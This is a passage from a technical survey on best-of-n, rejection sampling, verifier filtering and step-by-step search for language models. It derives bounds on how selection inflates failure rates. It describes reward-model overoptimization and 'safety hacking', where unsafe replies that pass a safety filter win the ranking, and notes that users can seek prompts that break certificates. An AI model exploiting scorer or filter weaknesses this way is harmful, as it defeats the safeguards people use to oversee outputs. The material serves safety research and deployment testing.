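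Their proof also shows that the win rate according to the scorer differs from the true win rate by at most n times the pairwise error. With 64 draws and an error of 0.1%, the gap is at most 6.4 percentage points. With an error of 5%, the bound reaches 100 percentage points at 20 draws, so it is useless from there on. Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n still overoptimizes when n is too large.

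This defence does not extend to guarantees about rare failures. However harmful a reply is, it counts as only one lost comparison, so if 1% of served replies are catastrophic, they lower the win rate by at most one percentage point. Sriraman and Block give this as the reason their conclusion is more favourable than that of Huang and colleagues, whose worst cases depend on rare outputs with extreme true rewards. A deployer can rely on the win rate when the aim is better answers on average, but not to support a promised failure rate of one in a million.

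### Plot failures by rank

The deployer can check a scorer by drawing outputs from the base model on the certified prompt and ranking them by score. Each prompt needs its own ranking, because selection is only among replies to the same prompt. The deployer then labels each output as acceptable or a failure, divides the ranking into bands and plots the failure rate in each. The labels should come from something other than the scorer, and preferably not from a similar model, which may miss the same failures.

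The plot should give most space to the top of the ranking, where nearly all winners come from. For a band from rank a to rank c, the share of served outputs is c^n − a^n. With 64 draws this gives:

| Band | Share of base-model draws | Share of served outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1% | 47.4% |
| Next 4% | 4% | 48.8% |
| Next 5% | 5% | 3.6% |
| Bottom 90% | 90% | 0.12% |

The deployer can estimate the failure rate after selection by multiplying each band's failure rate by its share of served outputs and adding the results. The top 1% may need narrower bands, because the weight rises from 34 to 64 within it. Khalaf and colleagues use the same weights on labelled base-model draws to choose n. The labels remain valid if the reward model changes, so the deployer only has to repeat the scoring.

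Someone should also read the highest-scoring outputs, because a failure rate doesn't show what the failures have in common, such as unusual length, a confident tone or text that imitates a high-quality answer. A shared feature suggests that the scorer is rewarding the feature itself, and that drawing more samples will produce more failures like these.

For common failures, the plot needs a few thousand base-model draws. The estimate relies heavily on a few top-ranked outputs, so for best-of-64, about 32 draws give the same precision as one served output, and 10,000 draws give the same precision as about 310. The deployer can save labels by checking only the 1,000 top-ranked draws, since the bottom 90% adds at most 0.084 times the base failure rate to the estimate.

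This check is harder when failures are rare. In the running example, 3 million draws contained no failures, so there is nothing to plot. The absence of failures in the top band doesn't lower the limit of 64 in a million either. Even if the scorer ranked every failure at the top, a sample with no failures would have none in its top band, so the band adds no evidence beyond the original count of zero.

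The deployer then has to collect failures another way, such as by raising the temperature, rewording the prompt or searching the tree of continuations. The scorer rates these failures as replies to the certified prompt, and the deployer ranks their scores against those of ordinary draws. If none of 192 collected failures ranks above 0.9, then by the rule of 3, at most one in 64 failures ranks that high, at 95% confidence. At the maximum weight of 64, those failures contribute at most the base failure rate, and the remaining failures contribute at most 0.084 times that rate. The limit after selection falls from 64 in a million to about 1.08 in a million. If one of the 192 ranked above 0.9, the limit would be about 1.7 in a million.

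The lower limit combines two statements, each at 95% confidence, so the deployer can claim only 90% confidence in both together. It also assumes that the collected failures rank like those the base model would produce under its certified settings. A kind of failure that nobody collected could rank at the top, and then only the limit of 64 in a million would hold.

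## Filter with a verifier: rejection sampling and filter-then-rank

A deployer who worries that the scorer favours failures can try to remove them before ranking. A filter is a verifier that accepts or rejects each output separately. Some systems serve the first output that the filter accepts, and others rank all the accepted outputs and serve the highest-ranked. In both designs, the failure rate depends on the failures that the filter accepts.

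### The distribution after rejection sampling

Suppose the verifier accepts a share a of the base model's outputs on one prompt, and the system keeps drawing until one passes. An output y that passes the test reaches the user on the first try with probability b(y). It arrives on the second try with probability (1 − a) × b(y), because the verifier has to reject the first draw, and on the third with probability (1 − a)² × b(y). Adding up all the tries gives

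s(y) = b(y)/a if the verifier accepts y, and 0 if it rejects y

This is the base distribution restricted to accepted outputs and rescaled to sum to one. Each accepted output's probability is multiplied by 1/a, so their relative odds stay the same.

In the running example, suppose the deployer replaces best-of-64 with a strict test that only 2% of draws pass. The factor is 50, and the limit on the failure rate rises from one in a million to 50 in a million. Wald's identity gives the same limit, since the system makes 50 draws on average. The rate gets that high only if every failure passes the test. In general,

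failure rate after rejection sampling = p × (share of failures that pass) / a

The failure rate users see is unchanged if failures pass the verifier 2% of the time, as other samples do, and falls to zero if no failures pass.

The ratio s(y)/b(y) is the same for every accepted output, so KL divergence and max-divergence both equal ln(1/a), or 3.91 nats at 2% acceptance. Best-of-50 has the same largest possible factor, 50, but its KL divergence is at most 2.93 nats. A deployer who knows the exact KL divergence of a rejection sampler can therefore calculate the factor of 50 from it, which is impossible for best-of-n.

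Rejection sampling also lets the deployer reuse the 3 million certification draws, if it saved them, by running the verifier over them. About 60,000 will pass, and each is a valid draw from the selected distribution. None is a failure, so the rule of 3 gives a limit of 3/60,000, which is again 50 in a million. To get back to a limit of one in a million, the deployer needs 3 million accepted draws with no failures. That takes 150 million draws in total, but only the accepted ones need a label.

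The acceptance rate depends on the prompt. On a prompt where one draw in 10,000 passes, the factor is 10,000 and the limit becomes 1%. A user trying to cause a failure can search for such prompts.

### A cap on the number of tries

Most systems stop after some number of tries, T, and abstain, for example by returning a fixed apology. Only the first T terms of the series remain, so

probability of serving an accepted output y = b(y) × (1 − (1 − a)^T) / a

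At 2% acceptance, with a base failure rate of at most one in a million, this gives:

| Tries allowed (T) | Factor | Requests with no answer | Limit on failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 1 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 85% | 7.5 |
| 64 | 36.3 | 27% | 36.3 |
| 256 | 49.7 | 0.6% | 49.7 |
| No cap | 50 | 0% | 50 |

The factor never exceeds T, however low the acceptance rate. On the prompt where one draw in 10,000 passes, a cap of 64 tries keeps the limit below 64 failures per million requests.

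That limit counts all requests, including those that get no answer. Among the answers that users receive, the factor is 1/a for every T. On the prompt with the low acceptance rate, 64 tries produce an answer for only 0.64% of requests, and up to 1% of those answers could be failures. A deployer who publishes a failure rate should state whether it is per request or per answer, and should check what happens after the last try, because a system that then serves a rejected draw no longer excludes anything.

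### False acceptances and false rejections

A verifier can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). These errors have very different effects when the system resamples after a rejection.

Suppose 1% of the base model's outputs on a hard prompt are right, and a seemingly good verifier passes 90% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 draws, 100 are right and 90 of those pass, while 9,900 are wrong and 495 of those pass. So 85% of the 585 draws that pass are wrong.

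The filter has still helped a lot. It is 18 times as likely to pass a right output as a wrong one, so it raises the odds of a right answer from 1:99 to 18:99. But more tries cannot raise the odds further, because each new draw faces the same verifier with the same error rates. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects:

chance of serving a right answer = (share of accepted outputs that are right) × (chance that at least one draw passes)

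Retrying increases only the chance that a draw passes. On the hard prompt:

| Tries allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 5.0% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 38.3% | 54.7% |
| 64 | 15.1% | 82.8% | 2.1% |
| No cap | 15.4% | 84.6% | 0% |

Right answers rise from 1% to 15% of requests, while over the same range wrong answers rise from 5% to more than 80%. A developer who tracks only right answers would miss the increase in wrong ones.

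Rejecting more wrong outputs would help much more here than accepting more right ones. If the verifier accepted every right output, the share of accepted outputs that are right would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it instead accepted half as many wrong outputs, that share would rise to 27%. For the share to reach 90%, the verifier could accept only about one in 1,000 wrong outputs.

False rejections mostly just require extra tries, but they matter when tries are few. In Iyengar's example, a language model judged whether each proposed fix was good for bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, filtering at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected working fixes and the system had no second attempt.

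Across a mix of prompts, retrying can increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong, even though it doesn't change that share on any single prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are like the one above and the other half are easy, with 90% of outputs right. With one try, most accepted answers come from the easy prompts, and 6% of all accepted answers are wrong. With unlimited tries, every hard prompt also gets an accepted answer, and 43% of all accepted answers are wrong.

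### Weak tests

Early evidence for this came from code. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by resampling until its program passed the unit tests. They used two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original tests miss many bugs. They used those tests as the verifier and a much larger set to check which programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but first converted them to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

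Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For some models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single draw, so no number of retries could match that accuracy. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts because, as in the mixed example, models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and the later acceptances came from hard ones.

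Stroebl and colleagues then scored a correct program as one point, an accepted wrong one as minus four, and no accepted program as zero. The best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama families, even with no penalty for computation. For some other models, wrong acceptances rose more slowly and the best number of tries was much higher, which they could not explain. On the hard prompt above, the same scoring gives an average loss of 3.2 points per answer, so the best number of tries is zero.

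Those models are old, and newer ones solve far more of these tasks, but the tests are no safer to rely on. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs from each of 17 models that passed HumanEval's original tests. The share rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

This is compatible with the earlier result because the percentages have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues compare the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose the tests pass every right program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 3%. On a problem that each model solves only 1% of the time, the figures would be 60% for the weak model and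 97% for the strong one. The strong model is better overall, but its accepted answers are less trustworthy than the weak model's on problems that each rarely solves.

A deployer who upgrades the base model therefore has to measure the verifier again. If the verifier gives a score, resetting the threshold may be enough, but a fixed set of pass/fail tests has no threshold to reset. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of two Llama models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of 19 reward models. When the threshold was reset for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19.

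Asking several verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Of 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate by 5.2% for wrong answers and 2.6% for right ones, in relative terms. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised it for right answers by 7%. Extra calls increase the share of accepted answers that are right when they raise the acceptance rate for right answers by a larger factor than for wrong ones. The deployer needs labelled outputs to check this.

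Another remedy is to abstain more readily. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, note that a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons learns which reply is better but not whether either is good enough. They let annotators reject every reply in a comparison, and trained a reward model whose zero point separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. Under ordinary best-of-n, the number of false acceptances more than doubled as n went from 1 to 32. A system that drew small batches and returned a reply only if it cleared a calibrated threshold had 70% fewer false acceptances. A system can reduce false acceptances just by answering fewer requests, so the 70% figure needs to be read alongside the share of requests left unanswered.

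### Certificates built by rejection

Besides weakening an existing guarantee, rejection can create one that the base model lacks. This method uses a second model that is less capable but known to be safe, and rejects draws that the base model is much more likely to produce than the safe model.

Vyas and colleagues designed a rejection sampling procedure, CP-k, to meet their near-access-freeness condition for copyright. They split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If a protected work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half was not trained on it. CP-k then samples from a third model, usually trained on all the data. It accepts an output if its probability under the third model is at most 2^k times its probability under each of the first two models, and otherwise draws again.

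An accepted output therefore starts with a probability of at most 2^k times its probability under the safe model. Rejection sampling then divides by the acceptance rate, so

probability of an output under CP-k ≤ (2^k / a) × its probability under the safe model

With k = 10 and half of the draws accepted, the factor is 2,048. If only 2% pass, it is 51,200. A stricter k can make the bound worse. Lowering k from 10 to 8 divides 2^k by four, but if acceptance falls from 50% to 5%, the factor rises from 2,048 to 5,120. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting k at the median of the log-ratios, so that half of the draws pass and dividing by a only doubles the factor. They also prove that CP-k changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1 − a, which is 50 percentage points when k is at the median.

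CP-k accepts the fewest draws on the prompts where protection is most needed. If a prompt makes the proposing model recite a memorised passage 99.9% of the time and CP-k rejects that passage, at most one draw in 1,000 passes. Any output that can pass becomes at least 1,000 times as likely as under the proposing model. If no output can pass, the procedure never stops.

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) adapts the method to keep a chatbot on its subject and caps the number of tries. Its method, VALID, uses a large general model and a small "guide" model trained only on text from the intended domain, such as medicine. The large model generates a reply, and VALID accepts it if the large model's probability for the reply is at most 2^(k × length) times the guide's, where length is the number of tokens. After T rejections, VALID abstains. The limit grows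 with length because the ratio between the two models' probabilities tends to multiply with every token, so a fixed limit would reject most long replies.

The bound is

probability of serving reply y ≤ 2^(k × length) × T × (probability of y under the guide)

VALID can serve y only if y passes the test, which means the large model draws y with probability at most 2^(k × length) times the probability the guide gives it. This bound holds on every try, and there are at most T tries, so the probability that VALID serves y is at most T × 2^(k × length) times the guide's.

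The guide's input doesn't include the user's prompt, so the right-hand side of the bound is the same for every prompt, including one written to break the system. If a prompt makes the large model almost certain to give some off-topic reply, the ratio also becomes very large, and VALID rejects the reply. T replaces the acceptance rate in the bound because the factor for a capped sampler never exceeds T.

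In an example from Emde and colleagues, the large model gives each token of two replies a probability of 0.1. The guide gives 0.05 per token to the reply within the domain and 0.01 to the other. With k = 2, the large model's probability may be up to four times the guide's per token, so the on-topic reply passes with a ratio of two and the off-topic one fails with a ratio of ten. If the off-topic reply has 20 tokens, the bound on the probability of returning it is (4 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^-28, for a single try and about 7 × 10^-27 for 64 tries. On long replies, raising k loosens the bound much more than adding tries does, because the factor set by k applies to every token and the number of tries multiplies the bound only once.

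| | CP-k | VALID |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model | Sees the prompt | Does not see the prompt |
| Factor over the safe model | 2^k / a | 2^(k × length) × T |
| If no draw passes | Keeps drawing | Abstains after T tries |

In the medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B with a 184-million-parameter guide and treated answers to general-knowledge questions as off-topic. With a single try, they could hold the bound for every off-topic answer in their test set to 10^-5 while wrongly rejecting 15% of medical answers. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, an item counted as correct only if the large model chose the right option and VALID accepted the full correct answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a bound of 10^-5 and 47.7% with a bound of 10^-10.

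Each of these bounds applies to one exact reply. A user who wants help with tax fraud does not care about the wording, and if a billion wordings each have a bound of 10^-10, the bound on their total probability is 10%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot sum over every off-topic reply, and certify the worst case in a finite list instead. VALID's certificate is therefore much weaker than the kind of guarantee the running example needs, such as "off-topic replies have total probability at most 10^-10".

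A guide that ignores the prompt also cannot tell whether a reply fits the question. A tax chatbot could answer "once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, because that is a sensible reply to a question about filing taxes. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide often cannot tell a statement from its opposite. VALID does little to make replies true, though it can restrict what a system talks about.

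### Filter first, then rank

Many systems draw n outputs, discard those that a safety filter rejects and serve the highest-scoring survivor. The filter tightens the n-fold bound, so the failure rate is at most n × p × (share of failures that pass the filter). If 1% of failures pass, the bound for best-of-64 in the running example falls from 64 in a million to 0.64 in a million. The deployer has to estimate that 1% from failures collected in some other way and, as before, unseen kinds of failure may behave differently.

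In Iyengar's data, ranking accepted outputs sometimes gives more right answers than picking one at random, and sometimes fewer. On MATH-500, returning the candidate with the highest combined verifier score gave 86% to 93% right answers, compared with about 81% when judges selected the answer. On GPQA, the same score gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

Wachi and colleagues study the question for safety. They use the term "safety hacking" for serving an output that passes the learned filter but is in fact unsafe. Let S(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let U(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. They prove that for any threshold t, the probability of serving an unsafe output is at least

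(1 − S(t))^n − (1 − S(t) − U(t))^n

and at most

1 − (1 − U(t))^n + (1 − S(t) − U(t))^n

An unsafe output must win if at least one unsafe survivor scores above t and no safe one does, so the probability of this event is a lower bound on the probability that an unsafe output wins. A safe output must win if at least one safe survivor scores above t and no unsafe one does, so one minus the probability of that event is an upper bound. The deployer can choose t separately for each bound to make it as tight as possible.

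Suppose no safe output scores above some threshold t, but 1% of draws are unsafe outputs that pass the filter and score above t. The lower bound is then 63% at 100 draws and 99% at 500. In other cases, the upper bound can be very small. In the running example, suppose 20% of draws are safe outputs that pass the filter and score above t, and only one failure in 100 passes the filter and scores that high. With 64 draws, the upper bound is about 1.3 in a million.

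The bounds also show that as n grows, the probability of serving an unsafe output can approach one, even if the filter admits very few unsafe outputs. This happens when unsafe survivors have the heavier upper tail, so that they greatly outnumber safe ones at high enough scores. That is true, for example, if the reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a wider spread for unsafe survivors.

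Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which 39% of draws are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the remaining 60%. Among the outputs that pass, safe ones have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model is right on average about both, but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe outputs and 1.0 on unsafe ones. The unsafe share of served outputs rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Picking at random among the outputs that passed kept the unsafe share near its starting level at every n.

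The number of draws alone did not cause this. Changing only the spread of the errors on unsafe outputs gave very different results at 8,192 draws:

| Standard deviation of errors on unsafe outputs | Served outputs that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (same as for safe outputs) | 0% |
| 0.6 | 69.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.96% |
| 1.2 | 99.98% |

With equal spreads, the unsafe share reached zero by 32 draws, because the reward model ranked nearly every unsafe output below the best safe one. With a spread of 1.0, the unsafe share comes to about 10% at 64 draws, so a deployer would not need thousands of draws to notice the problem.

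### The same filter with two reward models

The test on real language models was less extreme. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and drew 256 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered the replies, and the Beaver reward model ranked the survivors. They used a separate classifier from the HarmBench project to determine which replies were actually unsafe. The unsafe share of served replies rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256 draws.

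They then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the replies, the filter's decisions and the safety labels the same. This time the unsafe share fell to 6.8%.

An unsafe reply can win in two ways. Sometimes every survivor is unsafe, and sometimes a safe survivor exists but an unsafe one outscores it. Separating the two locates the difference:

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, 1 draw | Unsafe, 256 draws | No safe survivor | Unsafe outscored safe |
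|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The last two columns add up to the figure for 256 draws, apart from rounding. With either reward model, drawing more samples nearly eliminated the cases with no safe survivor. The remaining cases depended on the ranking. Beaver gave more of the very high scores to unsafe survivors, while Skywork gave more of them to safe survivors. A reply that complies with a harmful request can look more helpful than a refusal, so a reward model that prioritizes helpfulness may well prefer it.

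The filter's accuracy therefore could not predict whether ranking would raise or lower the unsafe share. The filter's errors determine the unsafe share among the replies it accepts, which is the failure rate without ranking, but not how a different model will score those replies. Llama Guard had the same error rate in both runs, yet the unsafe share rose by almost half in one and fell by a quarter in the other. Comparing filters also gives little guidance. ShieldGemma, a second filter that Wachi and colleagues set to accept about the same share of replies, started with a higher unsafe share than Llama Guard, but that share rose less under Beaver.

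The evidence for that smaller rise is weak, because the two ShieldGemma figures differ by only 2.7 percentage points and have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. All the labels also come from one classifier, which could mislabel the same replies that the reward model overrates. The evidence for the reversal between Beaver and Skywork is stronger, because both runs used identical replies and labels, but Skywork's good result covers only up to 256 draws. A few unsafe outputs with extreme scores, too rare to appear in that sample, could still be selected most of the time at larger n.

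A deployer can test a combination of filter and reward model by plotting failures by rank, as for plain best-of-n, but only among the outputs that pass the filter. The number of outputs that pass is also the relevant number of draws. Llama Guard passed 83% of replies on the prompts that Wachi and colleagues set aside for calibration. A filter with that pass rate leaves about 53 of 64 drafts to rank, so the reward model has almost its full influence. A filter that passes 2% leaves about one draft, so the failure rate depends almost entirely on the filter.

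## Select step by step: blockwise selection, beam search and tree search

The selection rules so far compare finished replies. Selecting while the model is still writing often finds a good answer with less computation, but it can shift the output distribution much further than choosing among the same number of finished replies.

### Selecting unfinished replies

The simplest method is blockwise best-of-n, which Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. The system samples n continuations of a fixed length, say 16 tokens, scores each together with the text before it, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It repeats this until the reply is complete. The user can read each block as soon as the system chooses it, whereas best-of-n has to finish every draft first. Mudgal and colleagues also matched the reward of best-of-n with up to ten times fewer draws.

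Beam search extends several partial replies in parallel. Yu, Li and Wang tested a version with K candidates at each step of a solution (*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). The system keeps the b highest-scoring candidates and draws K/b continuations of each. With K = 64 and b = 8, it keeps eight partial solutions at each step and draws eight continuations of each.

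Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial replies over many rounds. Each round starts at the prompt and follows branches that have scored well or that earlier rounds have rarely tried. The search then adds a continuation at the end of that path, scores it, and uses the score to update every branch along the path. Unlike beam search, it can return to a branch it left earlier.

All these methods need a scorer for unfinished text. A process reward model rates each step of a partial solution, typically by predicting whether it is correct. A value model predicts how the reply will turn out if the base model finishes it, for example the chance that the final answer will be right. Developers usually train a value model by having the base model complete many partial replies and recording the results.

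### A factor of n at every block

Suppose a reply has B blocks and the system draws n continuations at each. We can imagine that the model wrote every continuation the system might need in advance: n first blocks, n second blocks after each of those, and so on. This tree contains n^B complete replies. Each one, taken alone, follows the base distribution, and the user receives one of them. The n-fold bound for finished drafts therefore applies with n^B in place of n:

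probability of serving a failure ≤ n^B × p

Vijayavallabh proves the same limit for each individual output. Selection multiplies an output's probability by at most n in each block, so the max-divergence over B blocks is at most B ln n. Like the bound for finished drafts, this holds for any scorer.

The tree for beam search has K first steps and K/b continuations after each step, so the factor is K × (K/b)^(B − 1). The factor for a tree search that draws at most c continuations from any point is c^B.

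| Rule | Text generated, in full replies | Largest factor | Max-divergence (nats) | Limit if p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 whole replies | 64 | 64 | 4.2 | 64 in a million |
| Best of 8 at each of 2 blocks | 8 | 64 | 4.2 | 64 in a million |
| Best of 2 at each of 20 blocks | 2 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 13.9 | None |
| Best of 8 at each of 20 blocks | 8 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 41.6 | None |
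| Beam search, 64 candidates, 8 kept, 20 steps | 64 | 9.2 × 10^18 | 43.7 | None |

With 8 draws per block, the bound in the running example rises from one in a million to more than 100% at the seventh block, so it guarantees nothing after 20 blocks.

Blockwise selection can in principle push the failure rate close to 100%. Suppose a reply fails only if it takes a bad turn in each of its 20 blocks, and the base model takes each bad turn half of the time, so the base failure rate is (1/2)^20, or 0.95 in a million. If the scorer ranks bad turns above good ones, choosing the best of 8 draws at each block gives a bad turn unless all 8 are good. Each block then goes wrong 99.6% of the time, and all 20 go wrong 92% of the time. By comparison, best-of-64 on finished replies would return a failure at most 61 times in a million.

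The factor in this example is the number of different replies the system could have assembled from its draws. The system finishes one reply and writes only as much text as eight full replies, so a deployer would wrongly put the factor at one by counting finished replies, or at eight by counting computation.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. In its example, a model writes D random bits, and only one string is acceptable. Drawing whole strings until one passes takes 2^D × D token draws on average. If a perfect verifier checks each token and the system redraws only the rejected token, the average is 2D. For 20 bits, that is about 21 million draws against 40. With an average of two outputs' worth of tokens, the token-by-token search is certain to produce a string that the model would otherwise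 write about once in a million attempts. This makes search useful for finding rare right answers, but a bad scorer can make a rare failure just as certain.

A small n can therefore still allow a large shift. A deployer who replaced best-of-60 with best-of-six at each of 20 blocks would raise the largest possible factor from 60 to about 4 × 10^15.

The KL bound also adds up across blocks, giving a total of B × (ln n − (n − 1)/n) for B blocks. With 8 draws at each of 20 blocks, the bound is 24.1 nats, against 3.17 for best-of-64. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports this bound because the true divergence of blockwise methods is not straightforward to calculate. With 16-token blocks, the bound was 2.9 nats for n = 2, 9.4 for n = 4, 18.1 for n = 8 and 27.7 for n = 16. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to less than 10 nats because earlier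 work had found clear signs of overoptimization beyond that.

Selecting in smaller steps can improve quality somewhat. Vijayavallabh found that a language-model judge scored blockwise selection, with 64 draws for every ten tokens, about 4 points out of 100 higher than best-of-64 on whole drafts. But the largest possible factor for 200 tokens was 64^20. When both methods had the same total factor of 64, choosing among whole drafts did better.

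### Guarantees about a single step

Some guarantees apply to a single step, given the text before it, such as "after starting a delete command, the model omits the confirmation at most once in 1,000 times". Vijayavallabh gives an example in which choosing between just two drafts destroys such a guarantee. Each output has two tokens, each either 0 or 1, and the scorer ranks 11 highest, then 00, then 10.

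| Output | Base probability | When the system serves it | Probability after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10^-9 | At least one draw is 11 | 2 × 10^-9 |
| 10 | about 10^-6 | Both draws are 10 | about 10^-12 |
| 00 | 0.999999 | In all other cases | almost 1 |

In the base model, a first 1 is followed by a second 1 only 0.1% of the time. After selection, this happens 99.95% of the time, about a 1,000-fold increase, although no complete output has become more than twice as likely. The conditional probability rises because selection has almost eliminated the output 10, which used to account for nearly all outputs that start with 1. If 11 is even rarer among those outputs in the base model, the increase can be larger, so it has no upper bound that depends only on n and the block length.

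Users will hardly ever see this happen, since only about one output in 500 million now starts with 1. The n-fold bound still holds for 11 as a whole, but the guarantee about what follows a first 1 fails because the condition falls inside the block. A reviewer found that an earlier draft of Vijayavallabh's paper made this mistake by stating a guarantee conditional on all of the preceding text.

Conditional guarantees survive if the condition ends at a block boundary. Given the text served up to that boundary, the probability that the next block contains a given event rises by a factor of at most n. For an event spread over r blocks, the factor is at most n^r. A deployer whose agent issues commands could therefore make each block exactly one command.

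Such guarantees can also restore a limit on the probability of failure in the whole reply. Suppose that after every possible beginning, the next block contains a failure with probability at most q. Selecting among n draws of each block raises this probability to at most n × q, so a reply of B blocks contains a failure with probability at most B × n × q. If q is one in a million, with 8 draws per block and 20 blocks, the limit is 160 in a million.

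This condition is hard to meet because q must hold for every possible beginning. In the example with 20 bad turns, a reply that has already taken 19 of them fails half of the time at the next block, so no useful q exists. An evaluator who samples whole replies would almost never see that beginning, but a search with a bad scorer reaches it on most requests.

Even the multiplied limit can be useful for very improbable events. If a 50-token stretch of a protected novel starts on a block boundary and 64 samples are drawn for every ten tokens, selection can multiply the limit by at most 64^5, or about a billion. The median stretch in Vijayavallabh's test had a surprisal of 159.8 nats, so the limit on the probability of reproducing it is still below 10^-60.

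### Results that assume independent whole drafts

An output that is impossible under the base model stays impossible only if every candidate is sampled from that model. Some beam searches instead list every token in the vocabulary and rank the results by score alone. If the list includes tokens that the decoder normally blocks, the search can return text that the base model would never produce. The n^B bound also doesn't apply to these searches, because their candidates are not samples.

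The exact limit for independent drafts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also fails. If a beam search finishes 64 solutions, they are not independent, because many share early steps and the scorer chose those steps. The cap of n/(n + 1) on the win rate fails too. In the example with 20 turns, a scorer that only counted bad turns would rate the best of 8 per block above a single draw nearly always, which is more often than the cap of 8 times in 9.

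When selection happens step by step, plotting failures by rank no longer predicts the failure rate, because the search may drop the first step of a reply that would have scored highest when finished. To find the failure rate, the deployer has to run the search and check the replies it serves.

Rejection sampling also produces different probabilities when it tests each token instead of the finished output. In an example adapted from Botta and colleagues, a model writes three coin flips, and any result except three heads is acceptable. Rejecting finished outputs gives each of the seven acceptable results a probability of 1/7. Redrawing a token whenever no acceptable ending remains gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/4 and the other six 1/8 each. After two heads, the system redraws until it gets tails, so heads-heads-tails gets the 1/8 probability of three heads that should have been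 shared among all seven results.

This distortion can be extreme. Suppose a verifier accepts half of a model's replies outright. The other half start with a phrase that has only one acceptable ending, which the model writes one time in a million after that phrase. If the system checks only finished replies and redraws the rejected ones, about one user in a million gets that ending. If it checks and redraws each token instead, half the users get it. Software that enforces a format by blocking invalid tokens has the same effect without redrawing.

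### Verifier errors along the way

With learned scorers, search often loses its advantage as the search gets larger, though it would make failures rarer if every score were accurate. Yu and colleagues compared step-level beam search with repeated sampling, which draws independent solutions and keeps them all. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets, with either a value model or a process reward model as the scorer. For each problem, they checked whether at least one finished solution was right.

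Search beat repeated sampling when each produced one finished solution, but it fell behind as the number of solutions grew. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points at one solution, was behind at 16 solutions, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with a value model fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

The loss was generally larger on harder problems. The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH. The last row is for models trained without Level 5 problems.

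| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unseen in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used the value model. They had the base model complete each partial solution several times and called it viable if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the base model had produced viable partial solutions at some step, but the value model discarded all of them. In the rest, the base model had produced no viable partial solutions.

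This comparison favors repeated sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right. A deployer has to pick one, and an imperfect scorer may pick a wrong one. The 32 solutions from search also took about eight times as many candidate steps. The first column for each scorer is closer to what users get from a system that serves a single solution.

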